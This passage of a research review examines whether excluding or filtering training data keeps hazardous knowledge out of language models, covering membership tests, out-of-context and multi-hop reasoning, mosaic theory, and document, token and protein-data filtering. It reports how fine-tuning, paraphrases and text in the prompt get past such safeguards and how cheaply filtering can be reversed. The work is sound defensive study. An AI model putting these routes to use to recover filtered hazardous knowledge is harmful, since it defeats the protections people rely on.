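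### How exposure becomes evidence

Banaei and colleagues matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty. In their main analysis, which covered 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

A single exposure therefore has an effect, but how much of it a tester can detect depends on the reference model. Plain loss gave an AUC of 0.519. Using the published version of the model from just before the final training stage as the reference raised the AUC to 0.603. A reference model trained on the same data in a different random order gave 0.745, close to the 0.767 from the exact counterfactual. Few outsiders could train such a model, because they would need the developer's data and recipe.

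Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the effect on detection grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies in training | Rise in average log-probability | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

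The test began to catch most members between four and eight copies. The percentages are rough because each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so the threshold depended on one or two documents. They also assume that the reference is the exact counterfactual. Even with eight copies, if only one candidate in 500 were a member, 13% of the flagged papers would be members.

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, ten paraphrases eventually taught a model facts about as well as ten exact copies did. At the rates Shilov and colleagues measured, ten paraphrases add as much to the membership score as 1.3 to 3.4 exact copies. According to the table, a tester would then catch between 6% and 41% of the paraphrased documents, compared with at least 79% after ten exact copies. This comparison is rough because it combines three studies of different models, and because Shilov and colleagues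 measured their paraphrases alongside an exact copy of the text. Still, it suggests how a model could learn the facts equally well in both cases while the membership scores differ widely.

Even a change of format can weaken the signal. For some papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source, the markup that authors write in, and then scored text from the PDF. The two versions have the same content and most of the same words, but the effect on the PDF text was only about 35% of the effect on the LaTeX text. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 10% to 53%.

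Time and later training also affect the signal. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their initial effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept up to 82%. Early and late documents still ended up about equally detectable, because updates change the weights less towards the end of the stage and the later documents therefore had a smaller initial effect. The researchers then put both the re-run model and its counterfactual through OLMo 2's official post-training. On average, 89% of the effect survived, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 and the strongest signals often came from different documents than before. Post-training alone therefore does not explain a low score on a finished chat model.

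### One document or a whole list

A developer who excludes hazardous material will usually have a list of the documents, and a tester can learn much more from the whole list than from any single page. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990. They needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a collection, and this number rose to 14 with the retrained reference and 87 with the published checkpoint.

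These results depend on comparing the documents with similar ones that were not in the training data. The researchers compared 13 scientific papers, which they had never inserted into the training data, with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on many other inserted papers, and adding more documents to the test does not average away this difference between the papers and the posts.

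If the comparison is good, a low average score for a list of 50 excluded pages is fairly strong evidence that the developer did not train on the list. It is weaker evidence that the model has not learned the facts on those pages. A collection test can detect small shifts from any source, including paraphrases, but only if the reference model has not learned from the same paraphrases. If both models trained on the forum posts, both will have learned about slow cooling, and the difference between their scores will not show that the tested model has learned it.

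### Membership and recall in the Hubble models

Banaei and colleagues measured only the probabilities that the models gave to the documents, so their study doesn't show whether the models learned any facts from them. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models that people can use to measure both membership and recall. They pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text. They added passages from books, benchmark questions and short biographies of invented people to the training data, choosing at random how many times each text would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256).

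Each biography gave facts such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how well plain loss distinguished the inserted biographies from those that were never inserted.

| Copies of the biography | AUC, 1 billion parameters | AUC, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
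| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To test recall, Wei and colleagues asked the models to supply or choose a missing fact. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model was right almost 100% of the time when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to how people ask real questions.

The recall and membership figures come from different models. The near-perfect recall is for the model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the researchers found that models trained on more data memorize less from the same number of copies. The published numbers therefore can't be compared exactly at each rate. Still, both signals are strong by about 16 copies, so a low membership score would be useful evidence about recall if exact copies were the only way the facts could reach a model.

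The results after a single copy are less clear. Models trained on 100 billion tokens correctly answered more factual questions from the PopQA benchmark after seeing a question and its answer once. In the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, plain loss had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.54 for texts that appeared once. A model may therefore begin to learn an answer before a membership test can detect the text, but the researchers didn't report membership scores for PopQA.

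A page's average also doesn't show which facts the model has learned. When the prompt gave only a person's name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for biographies with many copies. Under the same conditions, they identified most of the other facts almost perfectly. A model might similarly have learned the ingredients of Tarn Blue but not how to cool it.

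In the Hubble experiment closest to the forum case, Wei and colleagues trained two models on biographies that were paraphrased differently each time they appeared. The 8-billion-parameter model could still supply the facts. When the prompt contained everything except one fact, it picked the right answer up to 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, and the biography had appeared many times, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. The smaller model could not generate the facts from the name alone, and neither model learned to answer benchmark questions from paraphrases of them.

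Wei and colleagues did not report membership scores for the models trained on paraphrases. These scores would show directly whether the original text still scores low after a model learns its facts from paraphrases in pre-training. The models are public, so other researchers could compute the scores. But these biographies might not show the effect clearly, because they consist largely of names, dates and identifiers, which the paraphrases had to repeat exactly. Learning the facts could therefore raise the score noticeably, as in the lower rows of the fact-token table. A long page of explanation with a few important details would be a better test.

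### Paraphrases in fine-tuning

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) measured both membership and knowledge after training on paraphrases. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either original or paraphrased text from five collections, including Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed. They then applied eight membership tests to the original text and had other language models judge the fine-tuned models' answers to questions. The results below are for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged.

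| Training text | Average AUC across the eight tests, by collection | Judged knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | About 0.5 | 47.8 |
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 52.8 |

Membership scores became much less informative when the model had trained on paraphrases, but its judged knowledge did not fall. Even the strongest test, which uses a reference model, dropped from an AUC of 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75.

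The evidence about knowledge is weaker than the evidence about membership. Training on the original text raised the judged score by less than two points over the untrained model, so there was little new knowledge to compare. The untrained model's average is also uncertain, because Ertan and colleagues report 47.8 but its five scores average 46.7. The model trained on paraphrases did not always have the advantage. On the collection of general web pages, it scored 49.4, compared with 51.6 for the model trained on the originals. The style of the answers may also have influenced the judges.

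How far the scores fall also depends on the training method. When all of the model's weights were fine-tuned on paraphrases, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8, so the scores fell only part of the way to chance. Pre-training leaves a weaker trace than fine-tuning, so its scores would probably start lower and have less far to fall.

### What a low score supports

To see how little a single negative result is worth, suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a page was or was not in the training data. The test wrongly flags 1% of non-members and catches a share $t$ of members. If it doesn't flag the page, the probability that the page was in the data becomes

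$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+0.99}.$$

For a document that appeared once in the OLMo 2 experiment, $t$ was 3.8%, even with the best possible reference. A low score would then lower the probability that the model trained on the page only from 50% to 49.3%. If the tester knew that the developer had included the page either eight times or not at all, $t$ would be about 79% and a low score would lower the probability to 18%. A low score is therefore reasonable evidence that the model did not train on many copies of a page, but weak evidence that it never trained on the page.

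The same calculation applies to the facts. In the illustration with ten fact tokens, the test flags 1.3% of pages whose facts the model has learned. A tester who starts with even odds that the model knows the facts would still put the probability at 49.9% after a negative result. Using the exact score instead of a threshold would help only slightly, since an AUC of 0.53 means the two groups of scores overlap almost completely.

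A low score is stronger evidence that the model has not learned a text's content when the text consists mostly of facts, such as a list of ingredients with exact quantities, because even a paraphrase has to repeat the numbers. Hazardous documents may contain both this kind of text and prose that can be reworded freely. A page could therefore have a low average score even though the model has learned the one table or instruction that makes it dangerous.

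Asking the model about the content avoids this averaging. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) used questions about particular people to detect whether a model had been exposed to them, with an AUC 0.07 to 0.17 higher than the best test based on sample texts. For Tarn Blue, the tester could ask why the bowls cracked.

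## How knowledge is assembled from fragments in separate documents

A forum post about slow cooling gives a model the whole fact in one place. A model can also get the content of the potter's page in pieces, from several documents that are not versions of the page. People use "assembly" for several different processes, and what a developer would have to delete depends on which one they mean.

### Three kinds of assembly

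A model can rebuild a string from overlapping pieces. Suppose one website quotes part of a potter's sentence, "Tarn Blue cracks unless the kiln", and another quotes "unless the kiln cools slowly". A model that has learned both can continue from the first into the second and produce the full sentence. Shilov and colleagues found a weaker effect of this kind when they scattered canaries through training data in short runs.

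A model can also collect facts about one subject that are stated in different documents. For example, a supplier lists the ingredients of Tarn Blue, a student's kiln diary gives the firing temperature, and a forum post gives the cooling advice. This takes no reasoning beyond ordinary learning, but the model has to get every fact right. If a recipe has six facts and the model has an independent 80% chance of knowing each, it knows the whole recipe only 26% of the time.

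Finally, a model can infer a fact that no document states. For example, a potter remarks in one document that Tarn Blue bowls crack only in the small kiln, and a catalogue gives a much shorter cooling time for that kiln. Together, the two documents suggest that the glaze needs slow cooling.

| Kind of assembly | Does deleting the potter's page stop it? | What else the developer would have to delete |
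|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the sentence | No | Every passage that shares a short run of words with the page |
| Collecting stated facts | No | Every document that states one of the facts, in any wording |
| Inferring the unstated fact | No | Documents that state none of the advice, perhaps including a catalogue that never mentions Tarn Blue |

Document exclusion fails in all three cases. But a search for short runs of words would find the quotations, and a good topic filter would find the three documents about Tarn Blue. Inference is the hardest to prevent because the catalogue looks irrelevant until someone reads it alongside the potter's remark.

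### Inferring what no document states

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses that term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in its context. The reasoning may happen during training or inside the network as the model produces its answer. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave the first systematic evidence that a fine-tuned model can state something that its training examples only imply. They asked whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints left in other documents, which developers who filter data also have to ask.

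Each experiment has a hidden value $z$, such as the identity of a city. The researchers generate training documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$ that each depend on $z$ but do not reveal it. They then ask the model questions of a different form, which it can answer well only if it has worked out $z$. None of the training documents appears in the prompt.

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
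|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from a code-named city to a known one | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of flipping a code-named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | An input and output of a code-named function | The function's definition | Defined most of the simple functions and struggled with more complex ones |
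| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct value an average probability of 80% |

The locations task is the clearest example. One distance from Sydney places "City 50337" somewhere on a large circle, and distances from several other cities narrow it down to one place. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer. After one pass through about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris. It could also use what it had learned to answer a question about what people eat in City 50337, giving the right dish an average probability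 of 57% when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer than when they fine-tuned it. On the locations task, it essentially failed with the examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model therefore probably learned the city's identity during training, rather than recalling distances and working out the city when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models, although the two may differ in more than size.

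The main reason for caution is that the models had already learned the answers under other names. GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris before it was fine-tuned on City 50337, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to an existing concept. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, when they repeated two of the tasks on Gemma 3 12B. Much of fine-tuning's effect amounted to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which they think steers it towards a concept it already has. Fine-tuning could not steer a model in this way towards a hazardous fact that a developer had really removed.

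Treutlein and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their models also learned functions such as adding 883, which rarely appears worked through in training data. But addition is familiar, so the models were still selecting from a kind of function they had already learned. The glaze fact is similar. A model trained on text about other glazes has already learned that some need slow cooling, and only has to infer that Tarn Blue is one of them. An unfamiliar mechanism would be much harder to infer.

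The effect also depends on the training method. When Wang and colleagues added trainable weights to every layer of Gemma, it learned almost nothing about the hidden cities and functions beyond the training task. When they added weights to only one layer, it did well on the function they tested and had some success with the cities. A developer could therefore get different results about whether a model makes such inferences from two training runs on the same data.

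Other follow-up studies examine what models infer about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code, and the model then described its code as insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the hidden cities because in both cases the model finds a pattern common to many examples. The insecure code result is less relevant to filtering, because "my code is insecure" is a broad description and a recipe needs exact details.

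Inferences of this kind can also be wrong. Based on experiments with five models, *Generalization or Hallucination?* traces both sound and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not they are causally related. If the potter with the small kiln also used red clay, a model might conclude that Tarn Blue cracks on red clay. A person relying on that answer couldn't easily tell whether it was true.

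### Joining two facts learned separately

The small kiln and its cooling time are a simpler case, with only two facts to join. Researchers test whether a model can join two facts by asking two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay, and then where Hay was born.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented families. They put the two facts about each family in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 families they also included two-step questions with answers, to teach the models to combine the facts. They then asked two-step questions about another 243 families. The models knew the single facts almost perfectly, but they answered the two-step questions no better than chance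 when they had to answer immediately, and well when they could write out the steps.

The result changed when the model already knew one of the facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. It also had some success combining two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document.

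*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned every individual fact, along with two-step examples built from some of them. They could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a training example, but failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. The lower layers correctly found the middle item (Hay, in the family example). The upper layers then had to look up the second fact, but training on individual facts had only taught them to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. Running the information through the same layers twice largely removed the problem.

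Facts from pre-training are easier to join, though the success rate depends on the type of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still succeeded about 80% of the time when the item linking the two facts was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

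Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that chain unrelated facts, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus some element's atomic number. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
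|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no reasoning, but it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%, perhaps because it lets the network do more computation before answering. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and could not completely rule out hidden reasoning.

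Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found another large improvement on an informal set of 24 prompts. Without written reasoning, Astra could handle roughly four or five steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol could handle two or three. One question started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was always right and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as a capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from passing information through the same layers more than once, which would fit the results from the small models. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent.

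### What written reasoning changes

Many current models write at length before they answer. Once a model has written down a fact, it can read that fact from its context and no longer has to carry it internally from one step to the next.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models combine facts stored in their weights with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. With reasoning turned off, models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly from memory, although they knew every fact involved. With four or more steps, they answered at most 12% correctly. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the same models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions.

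Small models may lack even this ability. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) reports that no 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens could reliably answer a two-step question about birth years, even with the facts in the prompt. The best scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The results from *ImplicitHop* suggest that larger models do not have this limit.

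A model that reasons at length can therefore combine two facts it learned from separate documents with little difficulty. It can recall that Tarn Blue cracks in the small kiln, write that down, recall the two kilns' cooling times and compare them. A developer who tested the model with reasoning turned off could easily miss this ability.

Finding the relevant facts is easier in these tests than in practice, because a phrase like "Russ's spouse" specifies which fact to look up first. A potter's question about why the bowls cracked doesn't specify this, so the model has to pick out kilns and cooling times from everything else it has learned about pottery. Long reasoning lets the model try many possibilities, but none of these experiments measures how often it would find the right one.

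Writing out steps also doesn't obviously help with evidence like the city distances. A model probably can't recite thousands of noisy measurements from training and then solve for the location, so it has to extract the pattern during training. Treutlein and colleagues did not test whether written reasoning could recover the location instead.

### Aggregation in secrecy law

Governments faced a similar problem before language models. In March 1979 the US government asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defendants argued that everything in it was already public. The government replied that it could restrict even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate and irreparable harm. It also argued that the core of the article had never been published.

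In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing Morland's article, partly because it contained important concepts that were not public. He also gave weight to the work of compiling the rest. Some of the information had appeared in scattered public sources, but Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant material from irrelevant and to ask the right questions. Warren thought the article could save a country time by helping it avoid dead ends.

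According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. The Progressive*, other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared that November. It remains unclear how much of the article came from public sources. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, *Washington Post*, 1979) reported that officials suspected scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. The case is therefore poor evidence that someone can assemble a secret entirely from harmless pieces. It is more useful as evidence that assembling one takes skill. Morland needed expertise to select and combine the relevant facts, and a model that can do this gives its user some of that expertise.

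Lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that items of little use by themselves can become significant in combination. David Pozen described this as a basic principle of intelligence gathering in a 2005 note, which Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* summarizes. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recounts that the FBI tested the idea in "Operation Mosaic", using seemingly innocuous information it had released, and that William Webster, then the bureau's director, published an article about the test in 1982.

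Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts the idea as a description of the world but notes that governments usually offer it as an argument for secrecy. The argument has no clear limit, because almost any item could be the missing piece of some mosaic, and an official who wants to withhold it need not show that it is harmful by itself. Pozen considered the theory inherently prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, similarly told Defense Media Network that the theory is vague enough to justify withholding almost anything on security grounds.

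### The cost of removing every fragment

The same objection applies to filtering. To prevent a model from inferring the Tarn Blue fact, a developer might delete the kiln catalogue, then other pages that give cooling times, then textbook explanations of why glass cracks when it cools quickly. Each could contribute to the inference, but they also contain ordinary knowledge that potters, engineers and students need. With hazardous subjects, the corresponding fragments include standard laboratory methods and basic science. Removing all of them from the training data would make the model much less useful.

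The objection is weaker when an inference depends on a rare link. In the glaze puzzle, the developer could stop this particular inference by deleting only the few posts that connect Tarn Blue with cracking in the small kiln, and could keep the catalogue. Filtering fragments is therefore practical if the chain includes something specific and uncommon, but very impractical if every link is general science. The city distances have no single link to cut, because thousands of examples each provide a little of the evidence.

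The developer also has to know which chains exist. A thousand harmless-looking documents form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so nobody can check them all. Filters usually judge documents one at a time. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for biological hazards, began by searching for words on a blocklist. About 92% of pre-training documents contained no more than two of the listed terms and passed without further checks. This reduces the computation the filter needs, but it also lets through any fragment that uses only one technical term or none.

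### From cities and glazes to hazardous subjects

The controlled experiments show that a model can infer a simple hidden value from thousands of training examples, and that strong models can combine several familiar facts without writing out intermediate steps. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can reconstruct a hazardous procedure after a developer has removed every document that states it.

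The hidden cities and functions came from special datasets in which almost every example was informative. In pre-training data, the useful fragments would be a tiny share of the text, mixed with errors and irrelevant material. A procedure may also involve many details, and a wrong inference about any of them could make it fail. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but they noted that the diversity of pre-training data might help. Scores on two-step and three-step questions have risen a great deal since then, so their doubt about the older models is not good evidence about what current ones can do.

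Researchers could study how models assemble knowledge from fragments with a harmless experiment. They could invent a craft with a few hundred glazes, clays and kilns, then scatter fragments of evidence about them through a normal pre-training corpus, making sure that no document states the facts to be tested. They would train one model on this corpus and a counterfactual model on the same corpus without the fragments, then let both reason at length about questions such as why a particular bowl cracked. Varying the number of fragments would show how much evidence a model needs, and removing one link in the chain of evidence at a time would show which deletions stop the model from inferring the facts.

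## What filtering a whole hazardous topic removes

A developer who didn't want a model to know how to fire Tarn Blue could try to remove every text about glazes instead of looking for versions of the potter's page. Unlike document exclusion, topic filtering doesn't need a list of documents, because the software classifies each text by topic. It can therefore remove a forum post about slow cooling even if the developer doesn't know the post exists and it shares no wording with the page.

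Filtering a whole topic also makes the developer's claim less precise. "We left the potter's page out" is true or false once the developer states its matching rule, but the truth of "we filtered out glazes" depends on where the developer drew the boundary of the subject and how much the filter missed. An outsider who finds one glaze page in the data hasn't refuted the claim about filtering, since no filter catches everything.

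### What each stage would catch

A pipeline usually starts with a term screen, a quick search for words typical of the subject. Texts that contain enough of these words go to a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be about the subject. If the estimate passes a threshold, the pipeline deletes the whole text or, in some newer work, only the tokens that concern the subject.

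Suppose the developer lists "Tarn Blue", "glaze", "kiln" and "firing", and sends every text with at least two of these terms to the classifier. The potter's sentence, the forum paraphrase that begins "After firing Tarn Blue", and the remark that Tarn Blue bowls crack in the small kiln each contain two, so the classifier checks them. The German translation contains only "Tarn Blue", and the catalogue with the kilns' cooling times contains only "kiln", so both stay in the data unchecked.

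| Kind of text | Term screen | Document classifier | Token classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase in technical language | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Paraphrase in everyday words | Often misses it | Probably catches it, if the text gets that far | Probably catches it |
| Translation | Misses it, unless the list includes foreign terms | Unreliable, unless it trained on that language | Unreliable, for the same reason |
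| Sentence on the subject inside a text about something else | Often misses it | Often misses it, because most of the text is harmless | Can remove the sentence and keep the rest |
| Fragment that never mentions the subject | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Topic filtering catches paraphrases much better than the string matching that developers use for decontamination. In *Deep Ignorance*, the term list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set. Most of these were scientific papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. However, the model was instructed to keep all technical terms in the articles and lectures, which made them easy to find. The list would probably miss more posts written in everyday words. About half of the text it flagged in the test was harmless.

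The classifier in the same study is weaker on translations. It was trained only on English, and the researchers suspect that this led it to flag harmless translation exercises. Their main corpus was in English, so the study doesn't show how much hazardous text in other languages the classifier would miss.

Running the stages one after another lets more hazardous text through, because the software deletes a text only if both stages flag it. If the term screen flags 98% of hazardous texts and the classifier flags 95% of those, the pipeline removes about 93%. The developer can avoid the extra misses by deleting everything the term screen flags, but this also removes much more harmless text.

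### Filtering dual-use biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried both options. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions. The filters targeted the subjects of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

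A language model extracted the screen's 6,178 terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 documents and set its threshold low, at about a 1% probability that the text was hazardous. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk passed the threshold, which helps catch a hazardous passage in a mostly harmless text.

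The "strong" filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web text the same way, but deleted documents from the final mixture only if the classifier also flagged them, which removed 5.0% of that mixture. Even a version that used both stages throughout added less than 1% to the training computation.

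| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two middle columns show accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. For the next column, the researchers tested each option separately and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

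When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. A model that guessed on all 1,076 questions would typically score within about 1.3 points of 25%, and the highest of the three filtered scores was only 1.8 points above 25%. On multiple choice, the filtered models did clearly better than chance, keeping between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

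The filters did little damage outside the hazardous topic. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad academic benchmark, from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak one left it at 44.8%. However, standard tests would miss many smaller losses, and the filters deleted some harmless text, including a news report about oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that a pandemic cut short.

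### Further training and text in the prompt

A low score could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that something stops the model from using it. Further training helps tell these apart, because hidden knowledge usually comes back quickly. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned the models on papers about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

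The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept much of the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking had only hidden it.

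The resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards but small in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for somebody who already has suitable text to train on. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expect the text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

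Filtering also didn't stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

This makes filtering less effective for a model with a search tool, which can retrieve the missing text itself. The researchers note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. That seems right for a fact that is easy to look up, but less so for material that takes expertise to find and combine. Circuit breaking impaired the models' use of supplied text, so it complements filtering. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the text in the prompt.

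### Removing tokens instead of documents

A magazine article about growing vegetables indoors may have one sentence on food poisoning. A filter that deletes documents has to either drop the whole article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford tested a filter that removes only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to show real hazardous abilities, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to keep biology.

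The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The researchers then either masked the flagged medical tokens, so the model still processed them as context but did not learn to predict them, or removed them by substituting a placeholder, so the model never processed them. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

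The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training computation. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent reduction was about 30-fold. Both reductions grew with model size.

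The factor of 7,000 may exaggerate how much useful knowledge the model lost, because it is based on loss on medical text, which the filter affects most directly. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' open-ended answers to ordinary health questions as at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Scores outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably.

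Filtering was also harder to undo than RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. At the largest model size, recovering the medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. That second figure is much lower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, models and attacks, so their results may not conflict, but the gap is a reason not to treat "ten times more resistant" as a general property of filtering.

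### Filtering in biological models

Developers of biological models have also used filtering as a safeguard. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein language model that learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words, excluded a large set of viral proteins. They found that this substantially weakened the model's predictions about viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions about other proteins.

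Those are single models. To study filtering at different scales, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with the architecture of ESM-2, an earlier protein model. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a filter can use these labels instead of a classifier's predictions. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

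The filtered models became worse at predicting viral sequences, while their loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models'. The effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had also found. The clearest example comes from a test that scores how well a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with laboratory measurements.

| Proteins | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, unfiltered | Same gain without viral proteins in training |
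|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

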